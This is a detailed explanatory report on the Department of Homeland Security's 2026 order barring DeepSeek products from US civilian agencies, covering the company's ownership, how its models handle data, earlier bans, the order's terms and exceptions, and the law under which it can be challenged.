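# The October 2026 Homeland Security notice barring DeepSeek from US civilian agencies

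## DeepSeek and the earlier US restrictions on it

On October 20, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a notice announcing an order that Secretary Markwayne Mullin had issued on July 24 about the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek. The order bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove those they already have from their computer systems, along with other companies' products that rely on DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek, as Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

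The notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, where agencies print their rules, proposed rules and official announcements. Publication in the official edition gives the public legal notice, which the web version of the Federal Register (2025) does not. By then the order had existed for almost three months without the public knowing of it. Officials had been restricting DeepSeek since January 2025, one office at a time, and the order is easiest to understand from the gaps those earlier bans left.

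### The company and its owner

DHS directed the order at Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. and its affiliates. Chinese business records list the operating company under a longer name, roughly "Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co." The difference probably matters little because the order also covers affiliates.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023. He had earlier founded High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek until the company took its first outside investment in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. American accounts therefore often call High-Flyer DeepSeek's owner, as Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers who advise government contractors, did in February 2025.

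Going by the shareholder records, though, High-Flyer and DeepSeek are best understood as sister businesses under Liang. Until April 2026, a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held 99% of DeepSeek and Liang held 1% in his own name. That month he paid in new capital, which raised his direct stake to 34%, according to DIGITIMES, and cut the partnership's to 66%, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital*. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) puts his combined direct and indirect stake in DeepSeek's Chinese company at 81.6% on August 6, 2026, two weeks after Mullin issued the order. Liang also owns 85% of one of the two main High-Flyer firms and more than 75% of the other, according to Yicai Global's *Nearly 200 Funds Owned by DeepSeek’s Founder Sign Up*.

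Liang's share has since shrunk, because DeepSeek raised a second, much larger round in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* described a deal of nearly $16 billion that brought in some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. State investors supplied about 27% of the money, compared with 2% in the June round, according to a Chinese summary of that reporting, 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). These investors included China Mobile and China Telecom. The new investors bought into a holding partnership managed by one of Liang's companies, which gives them a share of the profits and leaves him in charge. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts his combined stake after the deal at about 67.42%.

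The DHS order called DeepSeek a "privately-owned" company. That was accurate in July, and the company was still privately controlled in November, although the Chinese state now has much more money invested in it. DHS based its case on the power that Chinese law gives the government over private companies' infrastructure, not on who owns DeepSeek's shares.

### The models in October 2026

DeepSeek makes large language models, systems that write text and computer code in reply to a prompt. It became widely known in January 2025 with its R1 model. The company said R1 matched leading American models but had needed less than $6 million worth of computing power, a figure some in the industry doubted. By the end of that month, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in the United States.

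DeepSeek released previews of two new models, V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro, on April 24, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026). On July 31, a week after Mullin issued the order, an updated V4-Flash overtook V4-Pro on independent tests. On September 10, DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, retired V4-Flash and began phasing out V4-Pro. Since September 14, requests to V4-Pro have gone to V4.1-Flash, an arrangement meant to last until V4.1-Pro is released. The company gave no date for that release.

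V4.1-Flash matched the best closed American models of that month on some coding tests but scored well below them on hard academic questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it scored 36.8, compared with 56.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. An update on October 17, two days before the DHS notice became public, raised V4.1-Flash's score to 42.6. The update changed the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, but not its design.

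This turnover has no legal effect on the order, which covers a supplier and whatever it makes. But it complicates an agency's inventory of its software, since a tool that its vendor set up in June to call V4-Pro was calling a different model by mid-September, possibly without anyone at the agency having changed it.

### Where a user's data goes

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning the company publishes the weights and anyone can download and run them. People can therefore access the same model in quite different ways, and who sees what they type depends on how they access it.

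Most individuals use DeepSeek's own hosted service, either through the app or through the programming interface, which lets other software send text to the model and receive the answer. The model runs on DeepSeek's servers, so every prompt goes to them. An official who pastes a draft contract into the app, for example, sends it to a company in Hangzhou. DHS wrote in the order that these servers are in China and that people also hand over personal information when they open an account.

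Other firms also run DeepSeek's models on their own servers and offer access to them. The American chip maker Nvidia has offered the July version of V4-Flash as a trial service under its own terms, set out in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026). Prompts go to the host, and DeepSeek receives no data unless the host chooses to share it. The customer's privacy depends on the host's contract, record-keeping and data center locations.

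The remaining option is to download the weights and run them in-house. V4.1-Flash comes with the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running such models, lists the files at about 511 gigabytes and recommends at least 614 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a laptop has. One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips is enough, and a federal agency or a mid-sized contractor could easily afford one. Prompts stay on the owner's machines, and the model can run without a network connection.

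The objection that data ends up in China is therefore strong against DeepSeek's own service but weak against the other two arrangements. DHS was also concerned that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." Such a flaw would be present on any computer where the weights were installed.

### Civilian agencies, exclusion and removal

Civilian agencies here are the agencies of the federal executive branch outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community. They include the Treasury, NASA, the Commerce Department and DHS itself. The order does not bind Congress, the courts or the states, because they are not part of that branch. It also does not cover certain highly sensitive systems that civilian agencies operate.

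The order places two duties on these agencies, exclusion and removal. Exclusion bars an agency from acquiring the company's products or services, whether by contract or from a list of approved products. Removal requires it to take out any it already has. For example, if an agency signed a three-year subscription in 2025 to a research tool with a DeepSeek model inside, exclusion alone would let the tool run until 2028 but stop the agency from renewing. Removal requires the agency to get rid of the tool now or ask for an exception.

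Nearly everything American officials did about DeepSeek in 2025 was to tell employees not to use it, which is different from either of these.

### The bans of early 2025

The Navy acted first, telling service members in a memo of January 24, 2025 not to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity", at work or privately. It cited "potential security and ethical concerns" about the model's origin and use. Four days later the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, began blocking access to DeepSeek, which Defense Department employees had reportedly been using on government devices for about two days. Neither measure covered purchasing. Inside Global Tech, which gathered these early measures, describes the Navy's as a rule of conduct for its people and the Pentagon's as a block on network traffic.

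NASA was quick to restrict DeepSeek. Its chief AI officer wrote to staff on January 31 that they could not use it with NASA's data, on government-issued devices or over agency networks. This is stricter than an ordinary device ban because the rule on data applies wherever an employee takes the data. The Commerce Department barred its employees from using DeepSeek on government-issued devices in March, according to media reports that Global Trade Alert (2025) collected. The House of Representatives, which makes its own rules, had already told its staff around January 30 not to install DeepSeek on House phones, computers and tablets or use it for official business.

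States moved at about the same speed. On January 31, Greg Abbott of Texas became the first governor to ban DeepSeek and other AI apps with Chinese ties from state-issued devices. New York followed on February 10 with a ban that also covered state-managed networks. A day later, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia signed a broader executive order. It applied to employees and contract workers on state-issued devices, to state contractors using state equipment, and to anyone on the state's wireless networks, including visitors using their own phones. Tennessee has a similar ban, according to Reuters' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026).

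These were sensible emergency measures against an app that had gone from obscurity to the top of the download charts within weeks. They addressed the most obvious risk, that employees would type government information into a service in China. Virginia came closest to regulating suppliers, but its rule covered only what contractors did on the state's equipment, not what they sold to the state.

### The Senate bill

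Some members of Congress wanted one rule for the whole executive branch. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in the House on February 7, 2025. Senators Jacky Rosen, Jon Husted and Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version, S. 765, on February 27.

The Senate text of the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, to write standards within 60 days of enactment. These would require agencies to remove the DeepSeek application from their information technology. The standards would include exceptions for law enforcement, national security activities and security researchers, and an agency relying on one would have to document how it was limiting the risk. The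 bill covers defense as well as civilian agencies, but it contains no ban on purchases.

The bill's definitions are also narrow for a company that gives its models away. They cover "the DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service from High-Flyer or an entity it owns. Downloaded weights on an agency's own server are hard to describe as an application, and an American company's product that contains those weights is even harder to describe as a service from High-Flyer. The ownership test also fits DeepSeek less well than it once did, because Liang now holds a large part of the company directly. A lawyer could argue that a future DeepSeek product no longer comes from an entity "owned by High Flyer".

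None of this has been tested, because neither version has advanced beyond committee referral. In September 2026, the bill tracker PolicySoup still listed S. 765 as before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, where it was referred the day it was introduced. The last action on the House bill was its referral to committee on February 7, 2025, according to Congress Docket's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*.

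### What remained open for civilian agencies

Congress passed legislation restricting DeepSeek in December 2025, but only for defense and intelligence systems. Miller (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Remains Unrestricted by US Government Amid Growing AI Competition* that, as of June 2026, the Commerce Department had not put DeepSeek on its Entity List. A listing would have restricted what American firms could export to DeepSeek, but not what agencies could buy.

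In the summer of 2026, no government-wide measure barred civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products or required them to remove those they had. An agency's position depended largely on its own management. NASA had a strict rule and Commerce a narrower one. In October, Reuters wrote that "several" agencies had banned DeepSeek on government devices, and some may have had unreported internal rules.

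The largest gap in these restrictions was for other companies' products that ran DeepSeek models. For example, a civilian agency could have bought an American vendor's document-search tool that ran V4-Flash on servers in Ohio. Employees would not have opened the DeepSeek app and no traffic would have gone to Hangzhou, so neither a ban on the app nor a network block would have stopped them from using the tool. NASA's rule might have applied if "DeepSeek products and services" were read broadly. At most other civilian agencies, the purchase would have been lawful, and the buyer might never have learned which model the tool used.

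## What the notice and the order say

On October 20 the Federal Register published two DHS documents about DeepSeek, a notice and, in its appendix, an order. James H. Percival II, the department's general counsel, signed the notice (document 2026-21447), which announces the order and cites the authority for it but imposes no requirements. All of civilian agencies' new duties regarding DeepSeek come from the order, titled Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. Secretary Mullin issued it, with a copy to Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget.

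Percival said DHS had acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), "following review of the Federal Acquisition Security Council Recommendation and affiliated evidence." The Council is an interagency body that recommends such orders. The order itself is more detailed, according to Bot Mutiny's description the day after publication. It has a section on the risks DHS sees in DeepSeek, with footnotes to sources such as DeepSeek's privacy policy and a House select committee report. It also contains two commands to agencies, a procedure for exceptions and advice on what to do in the meantime.

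### The dates

The cover of the order gives July 24, 2026, as its "original release date". DHS filed the notice on Monday, October 19, and the Federal Register opened it to public inspection that day, then printed it on Tuesday. The order therefore first appeared publicly 87 days after its listed release date (EconoTimes, *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date*, 2026).

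Some early reports nevertheless treated the ban as an October decision. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, described it as coming "a couple of days after the release" of DeepSeek's latest model. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), responded on October 19 in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Prompt reactions like his made the ban look like that week's news.

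Other accounts had the dates right. Nagle (2026) distinguished the order from its disclosure in the title *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, and TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* traced the order to late July. Targeted News Service reproduced the opening of a paper by Chris Jaikaran of the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members of Congress. Jaikaran worded it carefully, writing that DHS had issued a "Notice of Order" on October 20.

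The order dates from July, so Mullin could not have been reacting to the model update of October 17 or to the state-backed money that DeepSeek raised that month. He also could not have relied on a joint advisory of September 8 from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that protects civilian government networks. In it, the agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting huge quantities of output from American models, most likely to train their own. Bot Mutiny points out that the order does not cite this advisory, which was issued 46 days after the order.

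### The unexplained delay

DHS does not appear to have publicly explained why it waited 87 days. The best clue is that it treated another company in much the same way at the same time.

DHS also issued an order against Acronis, which makes backup and cybersecurity software. It dated that order July 31, 2026, a week after the DeepSeek order, and published the notice on October 30, 91 days later and ten days after the DeepSeek notice. *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, sets out the terms. An older Acronis order, which covered intelligence agencies, took effect on July 11, 2025, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published it 69 days later, on September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

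Three orders are a small sample, but they make it unlikely that DHS held back the DeepSeek order because of something particular to DeepSeek, such as a trade negotiation or a model launch. A delay of two to three months seems normal for orders under this law. Officials may want agencies to find and remove a product before the government publicly calls it dangerous. That would make sense for Acronis, because its tools have deep access to the systems they protect and an announcement could tell an attacker where to look. It makes less sense for DeepSeek, because officials had been publicly warning about its app since January 2025 and one more warning would have told an attacker little.

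Because of the delay, the American vendor with the search tool in Ohio could have spent weeks in August preparing a bid to a civilian agency, with no way to know that the Secretary of Homeland Security had already ordered such products out.

### The purchase ban

The order first requires civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products out of procurement, "effective immediately after issuance of this Order." This requirement does not cover the agencies' national security systems or systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, the most closely held intelligence.

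DHS said the ban extends to agency-approved product lists, service provider equipment lists and e-commerce markets. Agencies get much of their software without negotiating a new contract. An approved product list contains items that an agency has already vetted, and an office can usually order from it with little further review, so a ban that applied only to new contracts would leave that route open. The service provider lists presumably cover equipment that outside firms may use when they run a network or another service for an agency.

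The e-commerce markets are online stores for federal buyers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs one called GSA Advantage. GSA's treatment of Acronis shows roughly what exclusion from such a store involves. In September 2025, the month the intelligence order became public, GSA announced that it had taken Acronis products off GSA Advantage, so federal employees browsing the store would no longer have found them. It also said it would remove them from its Multiple Award Schedule contracts, which are standing agreements with prices and terms that agencies can order from directly.

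DeepSeek gives its models away, so an analyst could download V4.1-Flash to an agency server without buying anything or going through a contracting officer or online store. If the order only excluded DeepSeek from purchases, that download might fall outside it.

### Removal

The second command is the one that could cover such a download. Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products from their systems "immediately after the issuance of the Order, or seek an Exception." The same applies to affiliates' products and to third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase DHS left rather vague.

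Bot Mutiny's account of the two commands mentions third-party products under removal but not under exclusion. On a literal reading, an agency could still buy the American vendor's search tool but would have to remove it as soon as it was installed. No sensible contracting officer would do this, and DHS surely did not intend it. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) treats the restriction on third-party products as applying to the whole order, and an agency's lawyers would probably advise doing the same.

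The word "immediately" is harder to apply. An administrator can delete the DeepSeek app from an agency's managed phones in an afternoon. Deleting the weights from a server takes minutes, but any program that relied on the model will stop working. Third-party tools are harder still, because the agency has to confirm that a tool contains a DeepSeek model, then persuade the vendor to substitute another model or replace the tool. An agency can't do that on the day an order arrives, so in practice "immediately" must mean something like "as soon as you can". DHS evidently knew removal would take time, since the order also includes advice for the period until DeepSeek's products are fully gone.

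DHS set no deadline for removing DeepSeek. It gave agencies 180 calendar days from July 31, until January 27, 2027, to remove Acronis. DHS may have thought that agencies needed time to install another backup system before switching off the one they had, whereas few of them would depend on a chatbot in the same way.

The DeepSeek order is stricter on paper than the Acronis order, but it may well be weaker in practice because it sets no final date. From January 28, an agency that still has Acronis is late unless it has an exception. An agency that is still working through its DeepSeek inventory that week can say that it began immediately and has not finished, which makes it difficult for an inspector general or a congressional staffer to tell slow compliance from none.

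DHS has not published a count of the affected systems or of the agencies that had DeepSeek on them, so outsiders currently cannot tell whether the order displaced hundreds of installations or hardly any. DeepSeek's own app probably had few official users by July, given the bans of early 2025. The number of third-party tools using DeepSeek is much harder to guess, because an agency would have had little reason to record which model a vendor's product called.

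### Interim measures

Until removal is complete, agencies "are encouraged" to monitor traffic entering and leaving their networks, add logging and controls against data exfiltration (the unauthorized copying of data out of a system), and flag anomalous activity. The Acronis order contains similar advice, so DHS probably did not design these steps specifically for language models.

How much traffic monitoring helps depends on how an agency reaches the model. It works well against DeepSeek's hosted service, because connections from an agency laptop to DeepSeek's servers appear in the network logs and an administrator can block them. It helps much less with the search tool in Ohio, whose traffic never goes to DeepSeek. Where an agency runs the weights on its own machine, monitoring would show any attempts to send data somewhere it should not go. That would help detect the hidden malware DHS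 worries about, but it would not reveal a flaw that caused the model to write insecure code or give bad answers.

All of this is voluntary, which is a little odd, because an agency that has not yet removed DeepSeek still faces every risk DHS described but does not have to address them while it works on removal. DHS probably saw no need for a new mandate because most agencies already log and monitor their networks under other rules.

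### Exceptions

An agency that cannot or does not want to comply may ask for an exception, which is written permission not to follow all or part of the order. The agency must make the request itself, so a vendor whose product is affected has to persuade its government customer to apply.

The request must be in writing and contain a "compelling justification". DHS gave two examples of what might count: the order's effect on the agency's ability to carry out mission-critical functions, and the national interest. The agency must also describe any other ways of limiting the risk if the product stays. CISA, which is part of DHS, reviews the request and approves or disapproves it in writing.

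A civilian laboratory that tests Chinese models for security flaws would seem to have a strong case for an exception. It cannot do that work without the models, and it could offer to run them on a machine with no network connection, which would address the concern about data reaching China. An office that likes a DeepSeek-based tool because it costs less would have a weak case. The Senate bill had an exception for security researchers, but under the order the laboratory has to apply for one and wait for an answer.

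It also had to request an exception "within 60 days of the issuance of this order." The order was issued on July 24, so the deadline was September 22. The public could not read the order, or learn that exceptions existed, until 27 days later.

Bot Mutiny observes that DHS did not explain in the notice how the 60 days relate to the July date. The period probably began on July 24, the date of the order. If it began only with publication on October 20, agencies would have until December 19. But the purchase ban and the removal duty also run from "issuance", and if issuance meant publication, the order would have had no effect for three months. Wiley reached the same conclusion about the identically worded 60-day window for Acronis. *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* counts from the signed order and finds that the window had closed before the notice appeared.

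### Whether agencies had the order in July

The exception window closed before publication, which is fair only if agencies had the order well before the public did. They very probably did, since Mullin addressed his commands to them, effective immediately, and that would have been pointless if DHS had kept the order to itself. He also copied in Vought, and the cover mentions a "release" on July 24, though nothing reached the public that day.

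All of this is inferred from the order's own text. No agency is publicly known to have acknowledged receiving the order in July, or to have removed anything because of it before October. There is also no public record of how many agencies asked CISA for exceptions or what CISA told them. It is slightly surprising that an order to the whole civilian government stayed out of the press for 87 days, but people are unlikely to rush to leak a message to technology and purchasing offices about one supplier, and offices that had already blocked DeepSeek would have had little to do in response.

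Even if every agency received the order on July 24, the timing left a problem with third-party products. Vendors know which model a commercial tool uses, but they had no reason to check for DeepSeek on the government's behalf until October 19. Federal contract clauses require contractors to look into their supply chains when they identify a new order of this kind, but they cannot identify an order that the government has not disclosed. Agencies could have questioned their vendors over the summer, and some may have. Otherwise, they would not have started to receive the information they needed to decide whether to seek an exception until about a month after the deadline.

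Suppose a civilian agency learned from its vendor in November that a tool it used every day to process benefit claims contained a DeepSeek model. The agency would have to remove the tool immediately, even though claims would then go unprocessed. That disruption is close to DHS's own example of a compelling justification, but it is unclear whether CISA would accept a request that late.

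## The law behind the order and how it can be challenged

A civilian agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product can ask CISA for an exception. DeepSeek itself cannot, but under FASCSA it can respond to the Council before an order issues and petition a federal appeals court afterwards. The law is in two parts of title 41 of the United States Code, which covers public contracts. Sections 1321 to 1328 create the Council and the procedure that Mullin used, and section 4713 gives the head of each agency a separate power over that agency's own purchases. The Defense Department used section 4713 in March 2026 against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic lost in court in September, and DeepSeek would have to persuade a court not to apply that ruling to its case.

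### The Kaspersky directive

FASCSA grew out of a dispute about Russian antivirus software, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* recounts. On September 13, 2017, Elaine Duke, then acting Secretary of Homeland Security, issued a directive about the products of Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow company. It gave civilian agencies 30 days to find any they were using and 60 days to plan their removal, which was to start at 90 days. DHS reasoned that antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer, and that Russian intelligence could exploit this access with or without Kaspersky's help.

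Duke acted under a law about the security of agencies' information systems. It let her order software removed from government computers, but not change the rules on purchasing. That December, Congress went further and banned Kaspersky products across the whole federal government in the annual defense authorization act. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* describes the interim purchasing rule that followed. It put a ban on Kaspersky products into all contracts finalized after July 16, 2018, including those for very small purchases and off-the-shelf goods, which are often exempt from such rules.

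Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the statute. A district judge dismissed the two cases in May 2018, and on November 30 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the dismissals. The appeals court held that the statute was a reasonable precaution and did not violate the Constitution's ban on legislative punishment without a trial. It did not decide whether the directive was lawful, because the statute would have kept Kaspersky out of government even if the company had defeated the directive.

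President Trump signed FASCSA three weeks later, on December 21, 2018. Officials had needed a directive, an act of Congress and a new contracting rule to deal with one supplier. FASCSA gave them a standing procedure for any supplier, and gave the supplier the right to reply and to go directly to an appeals court.

Unlike Kaspersky, DeepSeek is not barred from civilian agencies by any statute, so a court that struck down the order would reopen the market to it. That would change if Congress banned agencies from buying its products, but the Senate bill in its present form would not do that.

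### Sources, covered articles and supply chain risk

FASCSA orders apply to sources and covered articles. The Council's rules define a source as any nonfederal supplier, or potential supplier, "at any tier", so DeepSeek did not need a government contract to count as one. When a civilian agency buys the document-search tool from the vendor in Ohio, the vendor is the direct supplier and DeepSeek, whose model the tool uses, is one tier below.

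Section 4713 defines four groups of covered articles. The first is information technology, including every type of cloud computing, and DeepSeek's app and hosted service fall easily within it. The second is telecommunications equipment and services. The third is the processing of controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information that is not secret. The fourth is hardware, software and services with "embedded or incidental" information technology, which covers most things that contain a chip or software.

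An exclusion order can name sources or covered articles, but a removal order can name only covered articles, because only a product can be removed from an agency's servers. Section 1323 requires the Council to positively identify whatever it wants excluded or removed. "Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd." meets that requirement. Third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" may not, because the phrase describes a class of products without naming one. This phrase is probably the part of the order most vulnerable to legal challenge.

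The government must also be acting against a supply chain risk. The definition, which Judge Gregory Katsas set out in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, plant a harmful function in it, take data from it or otherwise manipulate it. These acts count only if they would surveil, deny, disrupt or manipulate the product's operation or the information on it. Because "any person" is not limited to the supplier, DHS does not have to accuse DeepSeek of planning anything if it can show that the Chinese state might use DeepSeek's servers to read what American officials type.

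### From referral to recommendation

The Council brings together officials from OMB, DHS, GSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Departments of Defense, Justice and Commerce. A senior OMB official chairs it, according to PubKGroup. OMB published the Council's procedures in an interim rule in 2020 and a final rule in 2021. Under those rules, the Council can review a supplier when one of its members refers the supplier to it, when any US government body asks in writing, or when a private person submits information that the Council finds credible.

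Nobody has said publicly who referred DeepSeek. The order's footnotes cite a report by the House select committee, so the request could have come from Congress, but DHS could just as easily have found the report during its own research.

The Council then assesses the risk. Its rules list ten factors to consider where they are relevant. They include:

- the product's access to data and its privileges on a system
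- the integrity of the software and everything bundled with it
- a foreign government's ownership of the supplier or influence over it, including the laws of the country where it operates
- known weaknesses that an attacker could exploit
- the ability of the supplier or the government to reduce the risk
- the credibility of the evidence

The risks that DHS listed for DeepSeek, as Bot Mutiny reproduces them, closely follow the first four factors. They include vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, as well as the concerns about data, malware and Chinese law. The accounts of the order contain much less about the last two factors.

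If the Council recommends an order, section 1323 requires it to explain its reasons, summarize its risk assessment, and discuss the less intrusive measures it considered and why they were not reasonably available. An obvious alternative for DeepSeek was to ban the hosted service but let agencies run downloaded weights on machines with no internet connection. The Council may have had good reasons to reject this option, for instance that agencies could not keep such machines isolated for long, or that the weights themselves might hide a flaw. But DHS published only the order, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Council considered it. The public accounts also do not give the date of the recommendation or mention any disagreement among the members.

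### Notice to DeepSeek and its chance to reply

After the Council makes a recommendation, it must notify the company concerned. The notice must state the criteria the Council relied on and, as far as national security and law enforcement interests allow, the information behind the recommendation. The company has 30 days from receipt to submit evidence and arguments against the recommendation. The notice stays confidential until the official has issued an order and told the company about it.

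If the government followed this procedure and allowed the full 30 days, DeepSeek received the notice by June 24, 2026, a month before Mullin issued the order.

Neither DHS nor DeepSeek appears to have confirmed that the company received a notice or answered one, and this is the most important thing the public does not know about the procedure. Bot Mutiny found no statement from DeepSeek in the October notice. Percival wrote there that DHS had reviewed the Council's recommendation "and affiliated evidence". Section 1323 also requires the Secretary to review anything the company submits. As a government lawyer, Percival would have had good reason to mention a submission, because it would show that DHS had heard the other side. He apparently did not mention one, which is weak evidence that DeepSeek never answered.

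DeepSeek had reasons not to respond. Its federal sales were probably close to zero, and a proper response would have required telling American security officials what Chinese intelligence agencies can and cannot demand from it, which would have been awkward for a company based in Hangzhou.

The confidentiality rule also makes this procedure different from Kaspersky's. In 2017 DHS named the company publicly at the start, then invited it to respond in writing before agencies began removing its products. Under FASCSA, the supplier responds in private before any public announcement. This is fairer to suppliers the government ends up clearing, because their names never become public, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government gave DeepSeek a real hearing.

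### The decision, notification and yearly review

The Council can only recommend orders. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether to issue them for civilian agencies, and the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence decide for their own agencies. Mullin was free to refuse this order. Outsiders don't have the recommendation, so they cannot tell whether he adopted all of it.

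When the Secretary issues an order, he must notify the company and give it the information on which the order is based, again subject to national security and law enforcement interests. He must also notify the congressional committees and leaders listed in the law, so they should have learned of this order in the summer. Section 1323 does not require him to tell the public, which is why DHS could lawfully leave the order unpublished for 87 days. The public accounts do not include when or how DHS notified DeepSeek.

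Officials must review every order at least once a year, so the first review of this one is due by July 24, 2027. Mullin or his successor can rescind it at any time. The facts will be less favourable to DeepSeek by the first review, because the company took money from Chinese state-backed investors in October 2026 and foreign-government ownership is a factor under the Council's rules. The law expires at the end of 2033 unless Congress extends it.

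### The Acronis order

Officials did not publicly use their power to issue these orders for more than six years. The first order to become public was the Director of National Intelligence's July 2025 order against Acronis, which PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes as Swiss-based. The order has no end date.

According to Morgan Lewis, the Acronis order covered every Acronis product and service, along with the company's parent, affiliates and subordinate organizations, and applied to the intelligence agencies and to systems handling sensitive compartmented information. DHS left such systems out of the DeepSeek order, so the two orders hardly overlap in the systems they cover. Until DHS issued its own Acronis order in July 2026, a civilian agency could still use Acronis for ordinary work.

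DHS also disclosed more of its reasoning than the intelligence office did in the Acronis case. The intelligence office posted the Acronis order on SAM.gov, the government's website for contractors, in an entry dated September 15, 2025. Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces the entry. It gives no reasons, but refers to information that Acronis received in a "Notice to Source" document and, for more detail, to an announcement on JWICS, the intelligence agencies' top-secret network. DHS published a summary of the risks it saw in DeepSeek, with footnotes to publicly available sources.

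The government confirmed that it had notified Acronis but did not say why it had acted. With DeepSeek, it gave its reasons but left unclear whether it had notified the company. For a company considering a lawsuit, the Acronis entry is in one way more useful, because it confirms that notification took place. For everyone else, the DeepSeek order is a clear improvement, because an agency's security staff can read the footnotes and judge for themselves how worried to be.

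The Acronis case also gives a first hint of how yearly reviews may go. The intelligence order's first review was due in July 2026, and on July 31 DHS extended the ban to civilian agencies, so the government's concern about the company had at least not eased.

### Going to court

Under section 1327, a company can challenge an order by petitioning the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of being notified of it. The case goes straight to that court without first going through a trial court, and the only further appeal is to the Supreme Court.

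The judges must strike an order down if they find any of five faults:

- It is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.
- It violates a constitutional right.
- It goes beyond the powers in the statute.
- It lacks substantial support in the record.
- The government did not follow the required procedure.

These grounds are similar to the usual ones for challenging a federal agency and, as written, are quite broad. DeepSeek could challenge the evidence about its models, the vague phrase about third-party products, or any failure to send it the Council's notice.

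The handling of evidence favours the government. The government must file the information the Secretary relied on and give the company the parts that are neither classified nor privileged. Only the judges see classified material, some law enforcement information and material from foreign intelligence surveillance. This secret material can support the order, so DeepSeek might refute every footnote in the published version and still lose because of a document it never saw. Whether the government holds such a document is unknown, and the phrase "affiliated evidence" could mean almost anything.

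The vendor in Ohio has much less access to the court, although it may well lose more money than DeepSeek. The order does not name the vendor, and DHS had no duty to notify it. Section 1327 also rules out bid protests, the usual way for a company to contest an agency's purchasing decision, and other suits over how agencies carry out an order. The vendor can still use the normal contract dispute process, for example to claim payment for work done before the agency dropped the tool. An argument that publication in the Federal Register made it a notified party too looks weak, because the statute refers to the notification that goes to sources named in an order.

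### When the 60 days began

This limit is separate from the 60 days that agencies had to ask for exceptions, although the two periods can cover the same dates. If DHS notified DeepSeek on July 24, the day Mullin issued the order, the company had until September 22 to file. Its right to sue would then have expired almost four weeks before the public learned of the order.

If publication counts as the notification, the 60 days from October 20 end on Saturday, December 19, 2026, and the federal appellate rules normally move such a deadline to the next working day, Monday, December 21. However, another federal statute treats filing a document for public inspection at the Federal Register as notice to the people it affects. DHS's notice went on public inspection on October 19, so a cautious lawyer would file by Friday, December 18.

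The September date is more likely correct, or one soon after it if DHS took a few days to notify the company. Congress tied the 60 days to the Secretary's duty to notify the source, which arises when he issues the order. The publication date matters only if DHS never contacted DeepSeek or notified it only through the Federal Register. Then the company would have more time and a better case, because it could argue that DHS had broken the statute's procedure.

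The Anthropic case does not settle which date counts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made his determination on March 3, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), and the department sent its notice the next day, according to Anthropic's petition (2026). Anthropic filed on March 9, within days of both, so the judges had no reason to decide the question.

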